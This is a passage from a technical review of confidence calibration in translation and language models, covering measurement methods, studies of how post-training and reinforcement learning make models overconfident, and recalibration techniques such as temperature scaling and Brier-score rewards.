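The calibration errors ranged from 2.9% to 9.8%. All five recurrent networks were overconfident. In the highest-confidence bin, the English–Vietnamese system had an average confidence of 0.98 and an accuracy of 0.82. The transformer, which was trained with label smoothing, was slightly underconfident.

The worst-calibrated token was the marker that ends a sentence. When one English–German system predicted this marker with a confidence between 0.90 and 0.95, it was right only 60% of the time. Kumar and Sarawagi suggest that the systems don't accurately track how much of the source sentence they have translated. In four of the five recurrent networks, calibration was also worse when attention (the weights the network puts on the source words) was spread over many words. These networks average the signals from the source words, so uncertainty about which word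 to translate next doesn't reach the output. Image classifiers don't have to predict when to stop or which part of the answer comes next.

Miscalibration can also change what a system writes. Beam search, the usual way to produce a translation, keeps several partial translations and extends the most probable ones. In an example from the paper, the correct translation is "That's awesome". The system gives "That's" a probability of 0.6 and "It's" 0.4, when the right values are 0.7 and 0.3. It then gives "awesome" 0.6 after "That's", and "ok" 0.91 after "It's". The system therefore chooses "It's ok", which has a total probability of 0.364, over "That's awesome", which has 0.360. With the right values for the first word, the totals would have been 0.27 and 0.42, and it would have chosen "That's awesome".

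Temperature scaling can therefore change accuracy when a model writes text. A single temperature lowered the English–Vietnamese system's calibration error from 9.8% to 3.8%, but its BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, fell from 26.2 to 26.0. A correction that also used the attention weights and the share of the source already covered lowered the error to 3.5% and raised BLEU to 26.6.

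### Training conditions and generation

When a translation system is in use, it continues from its own earlier tokens rather than from a correct translation. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *On the Inference Calibration of Neural Machine Translation*, found that one English–German transformer had an ECE of 1.39% when it continued correct translations and 15.83% when it continued its own. They attribute the difference to early mistakes, which put the system in situations that never occurred in training.

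Part of the difference may come from the scoring. Wang and colleagues counted a generated token as right if an automatic comparison matched it to a token in a human translation. If the human wrote "It's Paris" and the system begins "The capital", it will then predict "of France is" with almost complete confidence. Each of those words will count as a confident error, although the sentence is correct. The 15.83% therefore includes both real mistakes and differences in wording, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

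The paper also cites Kumar and Sarawagi as finding that translation models were well calibrated on correct translations, but five of the six models they tested were overconfident. Label smoothing probably explains most of the disagreement, since the only one of the six trained with it was the best calibrated. Müller and colleagues also found that label smoothing improved their translation model's calibration.

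In generation, smoothing reduced calibration error but still left it high. The system's ECE was 25.5% without smoothing or dropout and 14.3% with both. Wang and colleagues then varied the smoothing, using a strength of 0.3 for tokens that an earlier model had predicted confidently and none for those it had predicted with low confidence. This lowered ECE to 5.1%, with similar shares of overconfident and underconfident tokens. Model size had a smaller effect. Tripling the number of parameters raised ECE from 14.3% to 16.1%, while deepening only the part of the network that processes the source sentence left it at 14.3%.

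### The probability of an option letter

Multiple-choice questions avoid the wording problem by supplying the answers. If the question lists "(A) Rome, (B) Paris, (C) Lyon", the model only has to write a letter, and its confidence is the probability of that letter. Measuring it takes one run of the model and access to its token probabilities. This confidence is the closest counterpart to an image classifier's, because it is a softmax probability over a short list of exclusive options.

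In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested the calibration of four Anthropic base models, with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters, on large collections of multiple-choice tests such as BIG Bench and MMLU. The largest models were well calibrated, even on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases, and also when the prompt included a few solved examples. Across the BIG Bench tasks, however, a model's accuracy did not noticeably correlate with its calibration.

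Calibration depended on the format. It was worse in BIG Bench's default format, in which an answer can take several tokens, and when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above". The 52-billion-parameter model chose that option too rarely, even with 20 solved examples in the prompt.

That failure points to a limit of the method, which is that the probabilities of the option letters measure only how plausible each answer is compared with the others on the list. If the list were Rome, Lyon and Nice, the three probabilities would still add up to 1, even though none of the answers is correct. Image classifiers have the same defect when a picture belongs to none of their classes.

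Kadavath and colleagues also briefly tested a model after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a kind of post-training that rewards responses people prefer. Its probabilities looked very poorly calibrated, but a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected them on three tests. This is higher than any temperature Clarté and colleagues fitted to image networks. Since one temperature worked on all three tests, most of the error was general overconfidence. Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive reinforcement learning could distort the probabilities in ways that no temperature can correct.

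### The probability of a whole answer

Without a list of options, the obvious measure is the probability of the whole text. To get it, one multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer:

$$P(\text{answer}) = P(a_1 \mid q) \times P(a_2 \mid q, a_1) \times \dots \times P(a_n \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{n-1})$$

Here $q$ is the question and $a_1, \dots, a_n$ are the answer's tokens. This measure also needs only one run. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) tested it on the pretrained models T5, BART and GPT-2 and found it poorly calibrated on question answering.

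To capture more of the possible wordings, researchers paraphrased each answer by translating it into another language and back, then added up the probabilities. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) point out in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* that this improves calibration but takes extra computation, and that it can't help when a question has too many right answers to list.

Length is a second problem. A 20-token answer in which every token has a probability of 0.95 has a total probability of 0.36. Some researchers therefore use the geometric mean of the token probabilities. In the Paris example, if the longest wording has six tokens, its score rises from 0.20 to 0.76, while the one-token "Paris" stays at 0.40. These two scores add up to more than 1, so they can't both be probabilities of what the model will write. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*,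 note that this averaging has little theoretical justification. Image classification has neither problem, because each picture gets a single label and no two labels should mean the same thing.

### The model's own estimate that its answer is true

Kadavath and colleagues also turned open questions into true-or-false ones. The model first writes an answer, such as "It's Paris". They then show the model the question and this answer, and ask whether the answer is true. The confidence is the probability the model assigns to "True", which they call P(True). The wording of the answer no longer affects the confidence much, and the method takes one more short run of the model.

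They tested this on trivia, arithmetic, the missing last words of passages, school mathematics and programming. Without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With 20 examples it was reasonably calibrated, and answers the largest model rated above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, though less for long answers such as programs.

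Models judged their own answers less accurately than answers from smaller models. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers may be near the limit of what it can judge, or that it may be overconfident about them.

They also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer correctly. The training label for each question was the share of 30 sampled answers that were right. On trivia, which the models were trained on, the predictions were very well calibrated and had an AUC of 0.86. When the task was to supply a missing last word, the AUC was only 0.61 and the predictions were far too low. Training on four subjects, including this one, raised that AUC to 0.85. For models that reason before answering, *CALIBER* (2026) similarly separates confidence stated before the reasoning, which concerns the question, from confidence stated afterwards, which concerns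 one particular answer.

An image classifier can't answer questions about its own output. The closest equivalent is to train a second model to predict whether the first is right, as Chen and colleagues did for text classifiers.

### Verbalized confidence

A language model can also write its confidence down, as in "Paris, 95%". This works even when the developer hides the token probabilities, and it adds only a few tokens to the output. But next-token training doesn't require the written number to match either the model's accuracy or its token probabilities.

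Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters, to state calibrated numbers. They used about 10,000 questions on addition and subtraction, along with GPT-3's own answers. The target for each was GPT-3's accuracy on questions of that type. They then tested it on multiplication and division, and on questions with several right answers, such as "Name any prime number smaller than 100". Calibration error here is ECE with equal-mass bins, and all figures are in per cent:

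| Source of confidence | Several right answers, squared error | Several right answers, calibration error | Multiplication and division, squared error | Multiplication and division, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number, trained | 22.0 | 16.4 | 15.5 | 19.0 |
| Probability of the answer, untrained | 37.4 | 33.7 | 10.4 | 9.4 |
| Probability of "True", trained | 33.7 | 38.4 | 11.7 | 7.1 |
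| Same number for every answer | 34.1 | 31.1 | 15.3 | 8.5 |

The stated numbers were clearly best when there were several right answers. A model that could equally well write 7, 11 or 13 gives each a low probability, though all three are right, so its answer probabilities are far too low. On multiplication and division, the stated numbers had the highest error of the four by both measures, and a fixed number did at least as well. (A second comparison in the paper gives 12.7 instead of 15.5 for the stated numbers' squared error, so small differences deserve little weight.)

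The training targets also limit what the result can show, because they reflect how hard a type of question is rather than the chance that a particular answer is right. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that "10 × 10 = 100" could get a low target because most two-digit multiplications are hard for GPT-3. In a separate experiment, putting 50 examples in the prompt worked almost as well as the training. Lin and colleagues take this as tentative evidence that GPT-3 already represented something about its chances of being right.

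### Semantic confidence

Repeated sampling comes closest to the 0.90 in the Paris example. The researcher draws $M$ answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same, and takes the share of the largest group:

$$\text{semantic confidence} = \max_c \frac{n_c}{M}$$

where $n_c$ is the number of answers with meaning $c$. If 45 of 50 samples say Paris in one wording or another, the semantic confidence is 0.90. The image counterpart is simple. Drawing many labels from a classifier's softmax and counting them would just recover its probabilities.

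To group answers by meaning, Kuhn and colleagues treat two answers as equivalent if each follows from the other in the context of the question, as judged by a smaller model trained on natural language inference. On 300 hand-labelled cases, this model was right 92.7% of the time for trivia and 95.5% for questions about a given passage. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* instead uses another language model to reduce each of 50 sampled answers per question to a short standard form. Comparing the answers takes little compute, but generating them multiplies the compute needed for each question by the number of samples.

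Kuhn and colleagues computed semantic entropy, which measures how widely the samples spread over different meanings. In the Paris example, the entropy is 1.28 over the four texts and 0.33 over the two meanings. For OPT, a base model with 30 billion parameters, semantic entropy ranked right trivia answers above wrong ones with an AUC of 0.83. Ten samples contained 1.9 different meanings on average when the model was right and 3.9 when it was wrong. Kuhn and colleagues did not measure calibration, and they argue that calibration measures don't suit free text because nobody can compute the total probability of every way to phrase the right answer. Nobody can compute it exactly, but the share of samples with that meaning estimates it.

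The estimate has weaknesses of its own:

- **Few samples bias it upwards.** If two answers are equally likely, the more common one makes up 62% of ten samples on average, and 56% of 50, although its true share is 50%.
- **It depends on the sampling temperature.** At a temperature of 0.5, which gave Kuhn and colleagues the best ranking, one-token answers with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 would appear about 84% and 16% of the time.
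- **Several right answers still split the total.** "7" and "11" are both prime numbers below 100, but they don't mean the same thing.
- **The wording of the question matters.** Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, found that paraphrasing a question can change the distribution of answers. Spreading the samples over several paraphrases separated right from wrong answers better. (They call this calibration, but their measure is AUC.)

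### One model, several verdicts

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, compared these measures on five post-trained models of the time. They used about 1,000 trivia questions (TriviaQA), 1,000 science questions (SciQ) and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, all with free-form answers. GPT-4 judged whether the trivia answers were right, and GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, judged the others, including its own. What they call the model's conditional probability is semantic confidence from ten samples. For GPT-3.5, the ECEs were:

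| Source of confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic confidence | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| P(True), estimated from samples | 0.164 | 0.312 | 0.470 |
| Stated together with the answer | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| Stated in reply to a second prompt | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.431 |
| Stated for each of four guesses | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |

(They describe ECE as an average "(squared)" gap, so the figures may not be comparable with those in other papers.)

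On the science questions, GPT-3.5 was badly overconfident when confidence was measured from its samples, but fairly well calibrated when it stated numbers for four guesses. The way the model was asked for a number also mattered, with two methods giving ECEs of 0.234 and 0.340. Across five models and three datasets, a number stated together with a single answer had a lower ECE than semantic confidence in 12 of 15 cases. Numbers stated for four guesses had a lower ECE in 14 of the 15.

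Tian and colleagues compare the benefit of several guesses to the psychological finding that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives. But much of the benefit may come from lower stated confidence. Temperature scaling removed most of the difference in science ECE, leaving 0.084 for one guess and 0.051 for four.

Semantic confidence improved much less, to 0.180, probably in part because it is coarse. When all ten samples agree, the confidence is exactly 1 and no temperature can lower it, even though the model's true probability might be 0.95, which a temperature could correct. Sampling from the two Claude models also used a default setting that drops unlikely tokens, which makes samples agree more often.

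A lower ECE didn't always mean more useful confidence scores. On trivia, Claude 1's stated confidence had a lower ECE than its semantic confidence (0.049 against 0.074). But after temperature scaling, the stated confidence had a higher Brier score (0.160 against 0.117), because it separated right answers from wrong ones less well.

### Newer comparisons

The models in these studies are long out of date, and the stated confidence of newer models varies widely. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models that search for evidence before answering. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave almost all its answers a confidence of 90 to 100%. For those answers, its stated confidence averaged about 98%, but it was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the ordinary version of the test and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

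*ConfidenceBench* (2026) put 200 private multiple-choice questions to 15 models. It ranks models by Brier score, which rewards accuracy and decisiveness as well as calibration. Larger models and more reasoning generally gave better results, but newer models were not always better than older ones. Two models beat the human baseline, which was a single person.

Calibration also depends on the task. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers models from 2025, stated confidence was too high on logical reasoning and too low on easier science and reading questions, and it varied less than difficulty did. The correlation between stated confidence and the actual chance of being right averaged 0.94 for five reasoning models and 0.48 for the others.

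Studies still disagree about which measure is best calibrated. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites studies favouring each of stated numbers, token probabilities and agreement among samples, and shows that the winner can change with how researchers set up the comparison, even when the answers are the same. Asking for a number can also change the answer. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) found that its two prompts led to the same option on only 73% of exam questions in African languages. On questions where both prompts gave a usable answer, ECE was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probability, while in English the two were about equal. The gap in the African languages remained on questions where both prompts led to the same option, so different answers can't fully explain it.

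## 2023 to 2026: Post-training makes language models overconfident

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) includes two reliability diagrams. Both use the probabilities the model assigned to the option letters A to D on the same part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The pretrained model's curve follows the diagonal closely, and its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.007. After post-training, which included reinforcement learning from human feedback, the ECE is 0.074.

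These figures look small partly because they cover all four options of each question, not only the model's answer. If a model gives its top answer too much probability by $g$, it gives the other three too little by a total of $g$, so the average error over the four options is at most $g/2$. If GPT-4 was overconfident throughout, its confidence in its top answers was therefore too high by about 0.15 or more.

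Overconfidence varies with the model and the questions. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4's average confidence was 0.96, it was right 93% of the time. At a similar confidence, GPT-3.5 was right 55% of the time.

### Pretraining and instruction tuning

OpenAI didn't report which part of post-training caused the change. Post-training usually starts with instruction tuning, which trains the model on example requests and responses using ordinary cross-entropy loss. Reinforcement learning typically comes next. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured calibration at each stage.

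The pretraining experiments used Pythia, a family of base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. On ordinary text, next-token predictions had an ECE below 0.1 at every size, and calibration stabilized early in training while accuracy kept rising. Size and training time affected calibration more when the next token began the name of a person, place or other entity in Wikipedia text. On MMLU the models scored little better than chance, but ECE fell steadily with size because the larger models were less confident. This is a modest achievement, since random guessing with a confidence of 0.25 is also calibrated.

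Zhu and colleagues then instruction-tuned LLaMA-7B on equal amounts of data from Alpaca, which has responses written by an OpenAI model, and OpenAssistant, which has responses written by volunteers. Calibration generally got worse with each of three epochs, and Alpaca worsened it more. They suggest that this is because Alpaca's examples are too similar to one another. Training only a few added parameters, with LoRA, nearly stopped the decline. These results resemble those from fine-tuning BERT and T5 on small datasets, where repeated training also raised confidence more than accuracy.

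Reinforcement learning caused no significant further harm to calibration in this study, but the researchers used LoRA for that stage too, and LoRA had protected calibration during instruction tuning. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, by contrast, preference training caused most of the damage to a Mistral model's calibration.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six newer base models with their released post-trained versions on MMLU. They also tested whether the chat format, the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's, was to blame. In per cent:

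| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained (chat format) | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained (plain prompt) | ECE, post-trained (chat format) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 69.1 | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0 | 79.3 | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7 | 73.0 | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4 | 83.2 | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5 | 58.1 | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
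| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0 | 74.5 | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |

Post-training made every model more accurate but worse calibrated. ECE rose by 15.8 points on average, and the chat format accounted for only 2.7 of those points. In the chat format, the small Gemma model's ECE was about equal to its error rate, so its confidence was close to 100% on nearly every answer.

Nearly all the reported accuracies are multiples of 1/285, which suggests a test set of only 285 questions, five per subject. With so few questions, a perfectly calibrated model could have an ECE of 4 or 5% by chance. Most of the base models may therefore be almost perfectly calibrated, and the increase for the larger Llama model is too small to rule out chance. The comparison also covers post-training as a whole, so it can't separate the effect of instruction tuning from the effects of later training.

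### How a reward sharpens probabilities

In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, each response $y$ receives a reward $r(y)$, and training makes high-reward responses more likely. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training then maximizes

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)}$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the new probability of a response, $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)$ is its old one, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another gains nothing. The rate of change, $r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)} - \beta$, must therefore be the same for every response, which gives

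$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose a base model gives one answer a probability of 0.70 and another 0.30, and the first is right 70% of the time. The reward favours the first answer by 1, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The first answer's weight grows by a factor of $e^{2}$, or 7.39, so the new confidence is

$$\frac{0.70 \times 7.39}{0.70 \times 7.39 + 0.30} \approx 0.945$$

The model's top answer has not changed and is still right 70% of the time, so the model, which was calibrated, is now overconfident by 24.5 points. Training with cross-entropy loss would not have caused this, because the expected loss is lowest when the model's confidence in that answer is 0.70.

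Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite evidence that reward models, which predict human preferences, tend to favour responses that express high confidence, even when they are wrong. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) attributes overconfidence to "preference collapse", in which training concentrates probability on the preferred response, leaving little for the alternatives.

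The formula also suggests that temperature scaling can repair the damage if the reward rises in proportion to the base model's log-probability, $r(y) = c\log\pi_{\text{base}}(y)$. The new probabilities are then proportional to $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)^{1+c/\beta}$, which is equivalent to multiplying all the logits by $1 + c/\beta$, and a temperature of $1 + c/\beta$ reverses this exactly. Something close to this may have happened in the model that Kadavath and colleagues largely recalibrated with a temperature of 2.5. If the reward favours some answers for other reasons, it changes which answers are more probable than others, and no temperature can restore their original order.

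### Right-or-wrong rewards

Developers train reasoning models largely on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. The reward is typically 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward can cause overconfidence even though it depends only on whether the answer is correct.

Suppose again that the first answer is right 70% of the time and the second 30%, and that the model can't tell the two kinds of case apart. If it gives the first answer with probability $q$, its expected reward is

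$$0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$$

The expected reward is highest at $q = 1$. A model that samples its answers in proportion to their true probabilities is right 58% of the time, and one that always gives the likelier answer is right 70% of the time. The reward therefore favours certainty because sampled answers become more accurate. A penalty for moving away from the base model limits this effect but doesn't remove it. The expected rewards for the two answers differ by 0.4, so the optimal confidence is 0.84 with $\beta = 0.5$ and 0.99 with $\beta = 0.1$. Saying "I don't know" earns nothing, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, citing Kalai and colleagues (2025), point out that most benchmarks reward guessing in the same way.

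Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, prove a related result for training without a penalty. They state that any optimal model puts all its probability on a single correct response. This is slightly too strong, because a model that spreads its probability over several correct responses earns the same reward. Certainty is not a mistake on training problems whose answers are known, but it does harm when the model is equally certain about new problems. Image networks that classified all their training pictures correctly became overconfident on test pictures in a similar way.

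They also trained Qwen3-8B, a model that had already been through post-training, on mathematics problems. The method, GRPO, samples several responses to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its averages over five mathematics tests were:

| Source of confidence | Stage | Accuracy (%) | ECE | Overconfidence score | AUC |
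|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Before | 49.0 | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 |
| | After | 60.4 | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
| Stated number | Before | 46.4 | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| | After | 57.4 | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that the training made calibration worse, but ECE fell for both kinds of confidence because accuracy rose. They base their conclusion on the overconfidence score, which counts only bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, but this score also fell for confidence stated as a number. By the paper's formula, the score can never exceed ECE, yet in the table it sometimes does, which may be because they averaged over only the predictions in those bins. The clearer findings are that the model became more confident and that its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well.

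Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing the cause of overconfidence in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*. A model's entropy, the spread of its probabilities, usually collapses during this kind of training. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and recorded the average log-probability per token in right and wrong responses. Both averages rose, and the difference between them shrank. A small bonus for entropy reduced these effects, a larger bonus reduced them further, and a penalty on entropy made them worse. They didn't report ECE, but this pattern suggests that the concentration of probability causes the overconfidence.

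The same study suggests that models can become more accurate without this concentration. When training held entropy near its starting level, accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition kept improving and ended higher than with ordinary training.

### Answers presented as the model's own

Chat models also put more trust in an answer when it appears to be theirs. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed the six post-trained models a question and one possible answer, either in the model's own message or in the user's. They then asked how likely the answer was to be right. They did this for all four options, so the answers in the two conditions were identical. On average, placing the answer in the model's message had these effects, in percentage points:

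| How the model gave its confidence | Increase in confidence | Increase in ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "True" | 15.8 | 9.8 |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 | 17.9 |
| Phrase from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 | 26.1 |

Confidence rose for every model with every method. Training on human preferences is also known to make models tend to agree with users, but that tendency would have lowered confidence.

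Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking for a confidence, which needs no training. The benefit may be smaller in practice than in the table. Three of the four answers to each question were wrong, so almost anything that lowers confidence would have improved ECE. People mostly want a confidence for the answer the model chose, and these models chose correctly 58 to 83% of the time.

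In a similar test, the base models' stated percentages were poorly calibrated too, with ECEs from 17 to 52%. Base models are well calibrated mainly in their token probabilities, and this doesn't carry over to the numbers they write.

### Stated confidence in recent models

Token probabilities are a less useful measure of confidence for models that reason before answering. Once the reasoning ends with "the answer is C", the probability of the letter C is close to 1, however doubtful the reasoning was. Researchers studying recent models therefore mostly ask the model to state its confidence as a number.

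*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, a preregistered study, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models' average confidence was 88%, and they were right 79% of the time. One set, LifeEval, varies difficulty while keeping the task the same. Given a person's sex and an age the person has reached, the model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the actual probability, so the result doesn't depend on chance in individual cases.

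For the 1-year range, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, while the actual probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, they were underconfident, with an average confidence of 80.5% and an actual probability of 92.0%. The actual probability rose by 82 points between the two ranges, but confidence rose by only 46. Psychologists call this pattern in people the hard-easy effect. Confidence that responds too weakly to difficulty will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones, so underconfidence on easy tasks needs no separate explanation.

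Reasoning models did much better on LifeEval:

| | Reasoning models (5) | Other models (6) |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence (%) | 53.5 | 66.5 |
| Average actual probability (%) | 54.2 | 52.8 |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Confidences that are multiples of 5% | 61.1% | 91.4% |

The groups also differ in size and age, but DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 allow a closer comparison because they come from the same base model. R1, the reasoning model, had an ECE of 0.031, while V3 had an ECE of 0.124. The prompt asked every model to reason step by step, so writing out some reasoning doesn't by itself explain the advantage.

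This result doesn't contradict the rise in confidence that Ma and colleagues found during reasoning training. The questions in LifeEval are about probabilities, which a model can work out from what it knows about life expectancy. The authors acknowledge that the models may have seen the life tables in training. A model has no comparable data for estimating the chance that it has made an unnoticed mistake in a proof.

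ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested somewhat newer models with four kinds of multiple-choice question. A quarter concern objects moving in space and a quarter are calculations. Another quarter ask for a particular word in a well-known book. The rest are meant to be unknowable, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The Brier score here counts only the probability of the chosen answer, so it runs from 0 to 1. Guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25% scores 0.1875. Selected results, averaged over three runs for the models, were:

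| Model | Accuracy (%) | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7 | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| One human volunteer | 70.5 | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6 | 0.117 | 0.067 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 75.8 | 0.121 | 0.076 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 74.9 | 0.141 | 0.078 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0 | 0.145 | 0.096 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4 | 0.213 | 0.198 |
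| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3 | 0.367 | 0.344 |

Five of the 15 models scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and reporting their actual chance of being right. A perfectly calibrated model could have an ECE of about 0.05 on 200 questions by chance, so the best models were at most slightly miscalibrated.

The evidence on reasoning is weaker here than in LifeEval. GPT-5 had a better Brier score with standard reasoning than with low reasoning, but high reasoning did not improve it further, and ECE barely differed among the three settings.

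Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question. Strong models were also underconfident on the unknowable questions, where they usually stated 25% confidence but were right far more often. If nobody can know the answers, 25% is the right confidence, so the wrong options may have been easier to rule out than intended. In that case, part of this underconfidence comes from how the questions were written.

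Neither study covers models released in late 2026, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that later releases did not repeat the calibration test in the GPT-4 report.

### Using the base model as a reference

Base models are often well calibrated, so they can be used to correct their post-trained versions. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) fit a temperature that brings the post-trained model's probabilities as close as possible to the base model's. Ordinary temperature scaling requires questions with known answers, but this method requires only the questions.

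The method makes models underconfident when it is applied to all questions. Suppose the base model gives option A a probability of 0.6 and option B a probability of 0.2, while the post-trained model chooses B. Post-training has usually made the model more accurate, so B is probably right more than 20% of the time. Matching the base model on such questions pushes the temperature too high, in some cases without limit. Luo and colleagues therefore use only questions on which both models choose the same answer.

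This reduced the ECE of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct from 23.7% to 8.6%, averaged over the 57 subjects of MMLU. Temperature scaling with labelled answers reached 9.8%. Many subjects have only 100 to 200 test questions, so much of the remaining error could be due to chance. The reference can also be a different model; GPT-4o's ECE on medical exam questions fell from 21.2% to 7.0% with the Gemma base model as reference.

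A temperature fitted on one kind of question may not suit another. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead fine-tune the model with adjustable scales and offsets for its logits, chosen to increase entropy on held-out questions. They report the clearest gains on questions unlike the training data. Raising entropy reduces overconfidence, but a calibrated model doesn't have the highest possible entropy, so the method could overshoot into underconfidence. They acknowledge this risk and rely on ordinary cross-entropy training to limit it. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* also recommends further fine-tuning, with knowledge from the domain where people will use the model.

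### Rewarding accurate confidence

Another approach changes the reward. In a method called RLCR, the model states a confidence $p$ with its answer, and the reward subtracts a Brier penalty. In the simplest version, a right answer earns $1 - (1-p)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-p^2$. If the answer is right with probability $a$, the expected reward is

$$a - a(1-p)^2 - (1-a)p^2$$

The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence $p$ equals the probability $a$ that the answer is right, where it is $a^2$. For an answer that is right 70% of the time, a stated confidence of 0.70 gives an average reward of 0.49, while a stated confidence of 1 gives 0.40. The maximum reward also rises with accuracy, so accuracy and calibration don't conflict at the optimum.

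Ma and colleagues argue that they do conflict during training. Lowering an overconfident model's confidence means making its high-confidence responses less common, and those are more often right. Their proof treats accuracy as a fixed target, however, and so leaves out the fact that higher accuracy also reduces overconfidence. Their own method, DCPO, avoids the possible conflict by rewarding separate parts of the text. The reasoning and answer earn a reward for being right, and the confidence that follows earns one for matching the results. For Qwen3-8B, the averages over the five mathematics tests were:

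| Training | Source of confidence | Accuracy (%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Token probabilities | 60.4 | 0.248 |
| GRPO | Stated number | 57.4 | 0.372 |
| RLCR | Stated number | 56.5 | 0.139 |
| DCPO | Stated number | 60.8 | 0.128 |

Both methods greatly improved calibration. The evidence that RLCR sacrifices accuracy is weaker for mathematics. Among models that stated their confidence as a number, RLCR was less than a percentage point less accurate than GRPO on average and more accurate on three of the five tests. It was less accurate only on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, which have 30 problems each. The loss was clearer on one programming test, where accuracy was 26.7% with RLCR, 32.0% with GRPO and 31.4% with DCPO.

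DCPO's confidence reward can itself favor overconfidence. It penalizes the absolute distance between the stated confidence and a target. The target combines two parts: whether the response was right, and the share of responses in its group that were right. Suppose 70% of the responses to a problem are right, the model can't tell which, and the two parts count equally. The target is then 0.85 for right responses and 0.35 for wrong ones, and the model minimizes its expected distance by always stating 0.85. Penalizing the squared distance would instead make 0.70, the actual accuracy, the best choice.

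## 2022 to 2026: Explanations of the difference between language and image models

Base language models are mostly well calibrated, while image classifiers have been overconfident, calibrated or underconfident depending on the model. The leading explanation attributes this to how developers train the two kinds of model, not to a difference between pictures and words. It comes mainly from three papers published between 2022 and 2025, all with Preetum Nakkiran of Apple among the authors, and it has three premises:

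- A model is calibrated exactly when no simple adjustment of its probabilities would lower its loss on new data.
- Training removes such easy improvements on the training data.
- Base language models see most of their training text about once, so their loss on new text stays close to their training loss. Older image classifiers went over small datasets many times, and developers selected them for accuracy.

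Only the first has a full proof. Experiments support the other two, but in limited settings.

### Calibration as the absence of an easy improvement

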